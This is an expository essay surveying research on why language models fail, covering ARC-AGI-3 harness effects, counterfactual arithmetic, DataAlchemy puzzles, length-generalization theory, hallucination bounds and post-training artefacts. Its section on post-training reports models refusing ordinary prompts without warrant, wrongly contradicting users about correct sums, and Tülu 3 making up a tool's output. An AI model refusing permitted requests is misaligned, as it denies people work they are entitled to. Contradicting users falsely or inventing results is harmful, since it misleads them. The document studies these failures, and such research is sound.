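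ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced grid puzzles with small games. The system sees a 64 × 64 grid of colors and a list of allowed actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to solve levels or that it solved them using more actions than people did.

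Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the hidden games was 0.51% at launch. By July it had risen to 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under two different harnesses, the ordinary programs that run a model and pass it information. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two runs used different effort settings, but the gap was about as large when the setting was the same. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gave the same two scores and reported that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after publication.

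Faisal lists newer results with the same split:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

The training distribution is a poor explanation for the low scores in these pairs, because the weights and training data are the same under both harnesses and the games are equally new. Gemini 4 Argon misses almost half the available score under the standard harness, and this can't be because the games are further from what it learned in training. A much better explanation is that it loses track of its own earlier reasoning.

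OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program and check that program against what happened, which raised its score on the public games from 13% to 95%. They reran the games that went badly with more effort and kept the better score, so the 95% is somewhat inflated, but rerunning cannot account for most of such a large rise.

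Within weeks of its first score, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle unfamiliar games without any new training, so that score was not proof that it couldn't.

### Unfamiliar, harder or misunderstood?

A drop in accuracy on an altered task has at least three possible causes. The task may be unfamiliar, it may be harder, or the model may have misinterpreted the prompt.

Misunderstanding is the easiest explanation to check. Wu and colleagues gave each model a much simpler question that depends on the same convention. In base 9, for instance, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9, so it mostly understood the convention that it misapplied in the harder task. The 2023 version of Claude got only 47.5% right, and PaLM-2 got 53.5%. For those two models, a low score on base-9 sums may just mean that they didn't understand the instruction. The check isn't perfect, because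 a model may follow an instruction in a short answer but stop following it halfway through a longer one.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has one more distinct digit than base 10, and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But base 9 has fewer distinct digits and base 11 gives shorter sums, and GPT-4 still did far worse in both than in base 10. Among the altered bases, it did best on two-digit sums in base 16, which has the most distinct digits. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity.

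The effect of worked examples supports the same conclusion. A single example in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3% in base 8, which is common, but only from 38.6% to 48.1% in base 9. With 16 examples, it reached 88.4% in base 9. The model evidently could do most of these sums, but it needed many more examples in a rare base than in a common one. Wu and colleagues stress that the gap did not close entirely. Still, with 16 examples, a prediction that GPT-4 would fail a particular base-9 sum would have been wrong almost nine times in ten, even though base 9 still accounted for nearly all the errors.

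For other tasks the two causes are hard to separate. A musician who wants the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then shift it. This adds a step, so the altered task is harder for anyone who works this way, but the only reason to do so is that the usual key is more familiar. Wu and colleagues make this point about models, and it applies to people too. Human difficulty partly reflects what people have practiced, and most adults would also do badly at base-9 arithmetic if they had only ten seconds. Equal human scores on two versions of a task, as in the letter-string experiments, show that the versions are equally hard for people, given their habits and tools. Counting the steps in the solution, as in Mystery Blocksworld, is a more neutral standard where it is possible.

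### When the next model closes the gap

If a later model does as well in base 9 as in base 10, someone who believes that models fail outside the training distribution can argue that base 9 has since moved inside it. That argument is harder to defend for ARC-AGI-3, because there is direct evidence of how some systems learned the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents try a few moves, note which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save the notes in files they can consult later. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so the system's information about a particular game comes from its context and its files.

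A defender of the rule can fall back on defining the training distribution as a set of tasks, and argue that although the games are new, models now practice working out the rules of unknown games by experiment. Frieder did use reinforcement learning on records of his agents' earlier attempts for part of the work, and this may well be why scores rose. But if practice at exploring is enough to put a game with unknown rules inside the distribution, then a task's being new no longer puts it outside, and the rule gives no reason to expect failure on the next new game.

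The way people choose new tests is also a problem. ARC Prize says that its benchmarks must advance as models do. If designers choose tasks that current models fail and pass over equally novel ones that models handle, low scores at launch are close to guaranteed. Language models began with very low scores on three successive versions of ARC-AGI, which shows that designers could still find simple tasks that people solve and models don't, but doesn't show what share of new tasks are like that. Wu and colleagues chose tasks in a better way, picking ones that models did well on in the usual version, and they reported the results for all 11.

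The forecasts are also going out of date faster. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% to 99.9% (with a provider adapter) in less than six months. Predictions of this kind should therefore specify the task, model, harness and date. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. Howard distinguishes recombining ideas from going beyond them, so he has reason to predict low scores. If he said beforehand how low they would be, and for how long, the release would be a fair test of his view.

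## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

Researchers who train a model from scratch on text they generated themselves know exactly what is inside and outside its training distribution, while anyone who tests a commercial model on base-9 sums or scrambled alphabets has to guess what was in its training data. However, the models trained from scratch are usually small and learn only from the text the researchers gave them.

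### Letter puzzles

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Its test environment, DataAlchemy, generates puzzles that combine a short string of letters with one or more operations. Operation F1 is rot-13, which turns APPL into NCCY. Operation F2 moves the first letter to the end, turning APPL into PPLA. Given APPL and the instruction F1 F2, a model should write its working, which is NCCY and the remaining operation F2, and then the answer, CCYN.

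The researchers trained models on some of these puzzles and tested them on others. A response counted as correct only if both the working and the answer were right.

| Change between training and test | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New combination of two known operations | 0.01% |
| One operation never seen in training | 0% |
| Both operations never seen in training | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

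The test of a new combination is the most informative of these. The training puzzles used F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, and the test puzzles used F1 F1. The model had seen F1 as a first step and as a second step, but never twice in a row. It wrote out correct reasoning steps every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, it copied the most similar combination from training and finished the puzzle as if the second operation had been F2.

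In another experiment, they trained a model only on the operations F1 F2, in that order, and tested it on F2 F1. It got every answer right, although its working was always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that always applies F1 F2, whatever the instruction, still reaches the right answer. When the researchers replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order mattered, the model got no answers right.

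The other rows of the table are weaker evidence. If an operation never occurred in training, nothing in the data showed what its label meant, so a person would also have scored 0%. The length test is another case of non-identifiability. All the training strings had four letters, so a model that always writes four letters fits the data as well as one that follows the rules. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, the model answered with four letters. Models did better on new lengths when the researchers prepared the training text so that the models saw a range of lengths.

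Models also failed when the number of steps changed. A model trained only on two-step puzzles failed on one-step puzzles, and vice versa. To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more of the prompt, and insertions reduced it most. Deleting a letter also shortens the string, so part of this test repeats the length test.

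Zhao and colleagues repaired these failures by fine-tuning the pretrained models on a few puzzles of the missing kind. A share of 0.015% was enough for the models to learn the new combination quickly, which would be about 70 examples out of all 456,976 possible four-letter strings. They call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the training distribution.

### Do larger models fail in the same way?

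In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubts that we can learn much about real reasoning models from these results. His simplest objection is that the model had, by his estimate, only about 600,000 parameters, and he sees no reason to expect the same behavior from one with billions.

He also argues that applying operations in a fixed order is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning models try an approach, notice that it isn't working and switch to another, but these puzzles never require that. This is a good objection to the word "reasoning" in the paper's title. It matters less to the question about the training distribution, because a model that can't carry out a fixed procedure on new inputs has still failed on new inputs. He points out that the paper has no comparison with people, who also do worse outside their own field. A fair comparison would be hard, since any volunteer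 already knows the alphabet and has years of practice at following instructions.

In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on two-step DataAlchemy puzzles.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of puzzle | 100% | 100% |
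| New combination | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One or both operations new | 0% | 0% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |

These results show that size alone doesn't prevent the failures, but narrow training could still explain them. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format, which may be enough to override the models' earlier, more flexible behavior. Without fine-tuning, the models gave random answers, presumably because they had no information about what F1 and F2 stood for. Someone using a frontier model to solve such puzzles would explain the operations in the prompt, and these experiments don't test that case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

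### Why distance alone predicts so little

Zhao and colleagues draw a general conclusion, that the success of chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how far the test data are from the training data, and not on the model's architecture or scale. They support it with an inequality:

error on test data ≤ error on training data + 2B × TV + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible error on any example, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Like the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, this inequality gives only an upper limit. If a model is trained on four-letter strings and tested on five-letter ones, the distributions don't overlap, so TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so the inequality doesn't rule out any result in this test.

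TV is also 1 for any task in which all the test inputs are longer than all the training inputs, whether the task is sorting, copying or adding, and whether the inputs are one symbol longer or a thousand. Researchers have run many such tests, which they call tests of length generalization, and found that models do better on some of these tasks than on others, so distance from the training data, as measured by TV, does not determine how well a model does.

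### Programs that a transformer can run

A length-generalization experiment trains a model on inputs up to some length and tests it on longer ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks models can still do on the longer inputs. Their proposal is based on how transformers process text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can look up and combine information from earlier positions. RASP is a programming language limited to operations of this kind. It has no loops, because a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step as often as a long input may require.

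Zhou and colleagues restricted the language further and called the result RASP-L, for "learnable". A RASP-L program can check whether one position comes before another or move to a neighboring position, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the prompt. They conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if it meets three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
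- A short RASP-L program can do the task.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The last condition would have predicted the DataAlchemy length failure. If every training string has four letters, a program that always writes four letters fits the data and is simpler than one that handles other lengths. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, training on sequences of a single length also produced no generalization.

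#### Counting

Counting from one number to another is one task they expected to transfer. Given 2 and 5, the model writes 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end symbol. A short program chooses each new symbol as follows.

1. Find the two numbers in the prompt and call them a and b.
2. Look at the last symbol written. If nothing has been written yet, write a.
3. If the last symbol was b, write the end symbol.
4. Otherwise, write the next number up.

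This program does not depend on the length of the sequence. The training sequences contained up to 50 numbers and started and ended at random points between 0 and 155, so every number appeared in training and only the length of the test sequences was new. The trained models counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100 numbers.

#### Parity

One task they expected models to fail is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. People solve it by going through the string and switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1. This takes one sequential step per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It could instead count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, but a longer string can have a larger total than any in training. Models did no better than guessing on strings five or more symbols longer than those they had trained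 on.

Models succeeded at counting 50 symbols beyond their training data but failed at parity five symbols beyond it. Under the narrowest definition, all these inputs are outside the training distribution, because the researchers' programs had zero probability of generating them. If the distribution is a set of tasks, they are all inside, since finding the parity of 55 symbols is the same task as finding the parity of 50. Either way, counting and parity get the same label, so using it to rank the longer inputs by how likely a model is to get them right gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

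The conjecture also implies that parity should transfer to longer strings if the model writes its running tally into the text, because each new symbol then requires only one small step. Zhou and colleagues labeled the positions with letters and trained models to record the tally after each 1. For the string a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, the model writes "even", then "c, odd", then "d, even" (using plus and minus signs). Models trained this way on strings of up to 40 symbols all got perfect scores on strings of 50. For the task of finding the most common symbol in a list, Zhou and colleagues also trained models to write out intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a more complicated program. Writing these steps made the models worse, as the conjecture predicted.

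Another experiment tested unfamiliar inputs of the same length. The model received 20 bits and had to determine whether all were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so it could have learned to ignore them. In the test, a 0 could appear only among those five bits, and the model got every case right. The shortest RASP-L program searches the whole string for a 0, and ignoring the last five positions would make it longer. An older theory, in which a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, wrongly predicts that the model will ignore those bits. The test inputs with a 0 had zero probability in training, and the model's inductive bias led it to the right answer.

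### From a conjecture to a decision procedure

The original conjecture relied on people to find short programs. Zhou and colleagues could write them for counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying lists that have no repeats, but not for parity, ordinary addition or copying lists with repeats. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and they know of no practical way to find the shortest one. They also can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a model will succeed. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer starting from random weights may mix many computations together and never learn a short program, even when one exists.

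*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs work mainly by counting and comparing counts. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program marks each b that directly follows an a, counts the marks and accepts the string if there is at least one.

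One theorem shows that if a C-RASP program exists for a task, an idealized learner will handle inputs twice as long as those it learned from, once the training inputs are long enough. This learner fits every shorter input perfectly and prefers transformers that are simple by a particular measure. Real training isn't guaranteed to do either, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be.

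It is also possible to prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob sees the second half, each of length N. If a C-RASP program solves the task, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in C × log N bits, where C is fixed for that program. But to copy an arbitrary string of N a's and b's, Bob would need all N bits. For 1,000 letters, log N is only about 10, and N eventually exceeds C × log N however large C is, so no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings.

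Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose the settings based on accuracy at lengths up to 100, so only the results at lengths 101 to 150 are an independent test. The theory matched the results on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none.

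#### Two nearly identical languages

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for a given regular language, so answering that question no longer takes ingenuity. The prediction can be made in advance, without a trained model or a human judgment of what is unusual.

One of their examples compares two languages. Strings in the first are made of the blocks ab and bbaa, in any order and number, and strings in the second are made of ab and aabb. In the first language, the a's get ahead of the b's only during a short block and fall behind only during a long one, so counts can show the current position within a block. In the second, the a's are one ahead both after "a" and after "aab". After "a", the next letter can be a or b, but after "aab" it must be b, and in a long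 string counts don't determine which applies. The theory predicts that models will extend the first language to longer strings but not the second. Results for the two languages did diverge sharply in the experiments, although the longer strings were absent from training in both cases.

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 formal languages, using strings of up to 50 letters, to track the state of the machine that recognizes each language. They put a separator after each letter so that a model couldn't rely on just the latest letter. Models stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, and usually failed soon after length 50 on the others. Every model they counted had reached 100% at the training lengths, so failure to learn the task at those lengths can't explain the difference.

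The main chart shows the best run for each language, with settings chosen by accuracy on the longest strings. The failures are especially convincing because even the best run failed. The successes show what training can achieve, but typical runs may do worse.

### Does pretraining remove the limits?

All these models learned a single task from scratch. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same theory applies to models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They used copying and retrieval tasks. In one retrieval task, the model sees a list in which a symbol occurs several times and must say what is next to its first occurrence. Another asks the same about its last occurrence. C-RASP can express only the first of these two tasks, although they sound equally easy.

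A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested on inputs of 101 to 200. As the theory predicted, accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a program and dropped on every task without one. The tasks included copying, which transferred to the longer inputs when no symbol was repeated but not when symbols could repeat.

The theory was less accurate at predicting what pretrained models do without fine-tuning. Given five examples in the prompt and strings of up to 50 symbols, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, although C-RASP has no program for that, and did poorly at finding the first occurrence of a symbol, for which C-RASP does have a program. Strings this short may not reveal a limit on length, and models get far more practice from ordinary text at copying forward than at looking up first occurrences.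 The models were also better at finding what came after a symbol than what came before it. The theory doesn't predict this difference, and fine-tuning largely removed it.

Longer copying tasks showed some evidence of the predicted limit. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled mock Latin. Almost all the mistakes began at tokens that were followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. A model that copies by finding its last token in the original and writing whatever came next would go wrong at just these places. This prediction is more specific than most because it specifies where in an answer the first error will occur, but its value depends on how many tokens in such a paragraph are ambiguous. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

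*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies C-RASP to checking long plans, such as a list of moves in a block-stacking puzzle. To know whether a block is still on the table, a model may again have to find the most recent occurrence of something, in this case a move that put the block there or took it off. In the general case, this is equivalent to a task that no C-RASP program can do, so the theory predicts that a transformer trained to check short plans will not reliably check longer ones.

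It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, an old one, and they point out that a model trained on very long texts may rarely receive a longer input. The theory also describes what a transformer can compute in its layers before it writes the next symbol. Parity became easy once the model could write down its tally, and a model with access to a computer can copy a file without reproducing it token by token.

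## Errors on inputs well covered by the training data

A model's error may be high even on its training distribution. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues therefore only partly supports the claim that models are reliable inside that distribution, which usually accompanies the claim that they fail outside it. Several known mechanisms produce errors inside the distribution, and some leave signs in the training data that a developer could look for in advance.

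### Facts that follow no pattern

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong birthday that a model gives confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum rate of such errors for a model that has only been pretrained. They assume that the training text contains no mistakes and that users' questions come from the same distribution as that text, so neither bad data nor distribution shift can cause these errors.

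They begin by showing that a model that can't recognize valid statements will also write invalid ones. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort them by calling a statement true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

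error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the loss.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose 10% of the falsehoods lie above the cutoff and 15% of the true statements lie below it. Each group is half of the mixture, so the cutoff misclassifies 12.5% of the statements.

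1. Every falsehood above the cutoff has a probability of more than 1/E, and there are 0.1 × E of them. The model therefore writes one of them more than 10% of the time.
2. If δ is zero, the model gives 15% of its total probability to statements below the cutoff, the same share as in the training distribution. True statements account for at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to falsehoods.

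Adding these up, the model writes falsehoods at least 25% of the time, minus V/E, and 25% is twice the error rate in sorting.

A model can't infer whether a statement is true when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, so a model can know only the birthdays it has seen. To estimate how often a model will face a birthday it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues use a result from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

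In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose that is 20 million of 100 million birthday statements. The next question from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday never appears. Even a model with a perfect memory has to guess that birthday, and it will be right one time in 365. If it gives an answer as often as the training text does, its overall error rate will be 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%. The theorem includes a correction for chance and guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for a calibrated model and a corpus of this size. With 10,000 statements, the correction is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate.

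The unavoidable errors concern people the corpus never mentions, and the facts that appear once in the corpus only help to estimate how many such people there are. Questions about these people are outside the training distribution if that term means the corpus itself. They are inside it if the term means the process that produced the corpus, and in that case the model gets a fifth of in-distribution questions wrong.

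The argument covers only arbitrary facts. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) contrast the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model must have seen to know, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which it can work out. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results newer than the models' knowledge. Models made more correct discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A model that gives more probability to unseen statements will produce more true ones as well as more false ones.

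*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the original prediction on very simple models that choose each item in a list of film facts based on the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to 50%. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, even though the share of facts seen once stayed the same. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

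Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only before post-training. A model can avoid them by answering "I don't know", which makes it miscalibrated in the sense of δ. They argue that developers rarely reward this because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess is worth making. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The same pretraining data could therefore lead to many false birthdays or very few, depending on how the developer scores guesses.

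### Facts that the model has stored

Models also fail to produce facts that they have evidently learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two asking where Oasis played its first gig and two asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

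GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. The failures were concentrated among rare facts and reversed questions. Models had no such trouble with reversed questions when they could choose from several answers, so the facts weren't missing. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall without it. Requiring correct answers to all four questions is a strict standard, and the passages may have helped the models guess, although the researchers had selected facts that were hard to guess.

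Finding a fact in the corpus isn't enough to predict a correct answer, because the reversed question may be outside the training distribution even though the fact is inside it.

### Contexts with many correct continuations

The continuations of even a very common phrase can be hard to learn. Izzo compared the Pythia models with their training corpus and found that, among the most frequent contexts, the models matched the corpus worst where many continuations were possible. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, explain why this should happen. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times with a single continuation gives the model 1,000 examples of that continuation, whereas an equally common phrase with 100 equally likely continuations gives it only about ten examples of each.

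They analyze a simplified model of a network's last layer, in which each context has k equally likely next tokens. They find four separate costs of a large k:

- The number of contexts the layer can store falls in proportion to 1/k.
- The list of numbers that represents a context has to grow in proportion to k to be able to express every possible set of k continuations.
- The model initially learns a context at a rate proportional to 1/k, and later in training its remaining error is roughly proportional to k.
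- Training shows the model one randomly chosen continuation at a time, and this noise leaves an error of (k − 1)/(4k). It is zero for one continuation, 1/8 for two, and approaches 1/4 as k grows.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on text generated from the three-word sequences in TinyStories, so they knew the correct probability of every next word. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were less accurate for those with more possible next words. It consistently gave some probability to words that never follow the context. A model that samples from its probabilities will sometimes produce one of these words. Always choosing the most probable word would avoid most such mistakes, but it would also prevent the model from producing, say, 50 random first names on request.

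Nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text, so for larger models the researchers used OLMo-2 13B's probabilities instead and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version departed from them. The mismatch again grew with ambiguity. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, ambiguity accounted for up to 37% of the variation in the mismatch, with both on logarithmic scales. This is weaker evidence than the small experiment because the 13B model also makes errors.

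The small model also did very well on some rare contexts. In 61% of these cases, it could have found the next token by copying what followed the current token earlier in the passage, compared with 11% elsewhere. Judging by frequency alone would therefore overestimate the model's performance on some contexts and underestimate it on others. Zucchet and colleagues expect ambiguity to have less effect on larger models, but still some effect at any size.

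### Grammatical errors that form early

A model can also learn the wrong preference from frequent words. For *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested its grammar throughout training. Their test, BLiMP, has 67 classes of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. In 34 classes, the model favored the grammatical sentences early and kept doing so. In nine, it favored the ungrammatical sentences at first but later switched. In the other 24, it favored the ungrammatical sentences early and still did so late in training.

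"Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. To tell them apart, a model must relate the word after "is" to the end of the sentence. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large corpus of American English. A model that looked only at pairs of neighboring words would therefore favor the ungrammatical sentence, giving it an average perplexity of about 96, compared with 1,351 for the grammatical one.

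Manna and colleagues suggest that a network behaves roughly like such a word-pair model early in training. If word pairs favor the wrong sentence at that stage, the network adopts the wrong preference, and later evidence is too weak to reverse it. They judge that this explanation fits 12 of the 14 classes the network got wrong and all 30 it got right from the start. A rule that predicts errors wherever word pairs favor the wrong sentence would thus have an AUROC of about 0.93 on these 44 classes.

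That figure is almost certainly too high. The researchers already knew the model's results when they judged each class by inspection, and they set aside 14 other classes as barely separated or badly constructed. They planned to repeat the test with word-pair statistics computed from the training text, which would be a proper advance prediction. GPT-2, an older but more thoroughly trained model, did better on BLiMP, so more training may remove many of these errors.

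### Accidental lessons from post-training

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 may reply that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5 + 8 = 13. Small sums are surely among the best-covered material in any model's training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) attributes failures like this to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, or chunks, that each teach one behavior. If the coding examples happen to use unusually formal language, a model can learn to write code when a user sounds formal instead of when a user asks for code, because both rules fit the data.

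#### Searching for bad prompts

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which needs only a description of an unwanted behavior and the ability to send prompts to the model. It starts with a long list of features of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian", taken from a public post-training dataset. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick up to five features at random and have a language model write a prompt that combines them. Do this about 360 times.
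2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behavior.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts so far, and make their features more likely to be picked in the next round.

The researchers typically ran 15 such searches in parallel and examined the top 75 results for each model and behavior. In searches for unwarranted refusals, all 75 results qualified for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Opus 4.5. In searches for cases where the model wrongly contradicts the user, 52% of the results qualified for Haiku and 9% for Opus. The searches selected prompts that cause failures, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet them. Newer models have since replaced all five models.

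However, the failures often recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts and resampled the answers, with average failure rates mostly in the tens of percent. Asked each question 20 times, Haiku always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It is hard to imagine a measure of distance from the training data that would separate the last two questions.

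#### Tracing them to the data

A second tool, TURF, searches the post-training data for the source of a failure. It describes what was wrong with the response, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses, and counts the features that the prompts for those responses share. The researchers applied it to Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its post-training data.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. In TURF's search for training responses with extensive code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with such vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

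Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training prompts are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, and the model had learned to reject questions in this form even when the person was the real inventor. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true inventions, and the false rejections became less common. This is good evidence that the examples caused the problem.

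Putting other text before the question also reduced the false rejections, even when that text was more examples of rejections. Murray and colleagues think this works by pulling the model away from its training distribution. If they are right, the model does worse on questions that closely resemble its training examples than on the same questions in a less familiar setting, which is the opposite of what the claim about training distributions predicts.

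Some of these patterns lowered benchmark scores. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers call a Python algebra library that the model can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, Tülu 3 called the library 50% more often, made up the library's output, and got more answers wrong. In another test, they rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions, without making them harder, in the style of a Tülu 3 dataset that asks for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, scored about the same.

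### Whether anyone predicted these failures

Murray and colleagues mostly found failures by searching and explained them afterwards. This is still much better than saying that a prompt must have been outside the distribution, because TURF identifies a specific pattern that researchers can count and remove. The patterns also led to new predictions, such as the effect of adding LaTeX. But the researchers could not predict which habits later reinforcement learning would strengthen and which it would weaken. They also had no training data for Claude and GPT against which to check their explanation.

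Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked in the other direction, from the training data to the model's behavior. They searched 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's data for features of prompts and responses that unexpectedly occur together, and found that many answers to mathematics problems contain "I hope it is correct". When they gave the model new prompts, they found that it had learned the phrase and even used it in answers to some coding questions that had several parts and involved a character. They had predicted the model's behavior from its data, but the behavior was harmless and this is a single case. They don't report how many other odd correlations in the data had no effect on the model.

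In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the size of such effects before training. They used datasets that shift a model's preferences even though people and language models had removed anything that looked relevant to those preferences. Their method averages the internal activity that the training examples produce in the model before it is trained on them, then adds this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often it named each item as its favorite.

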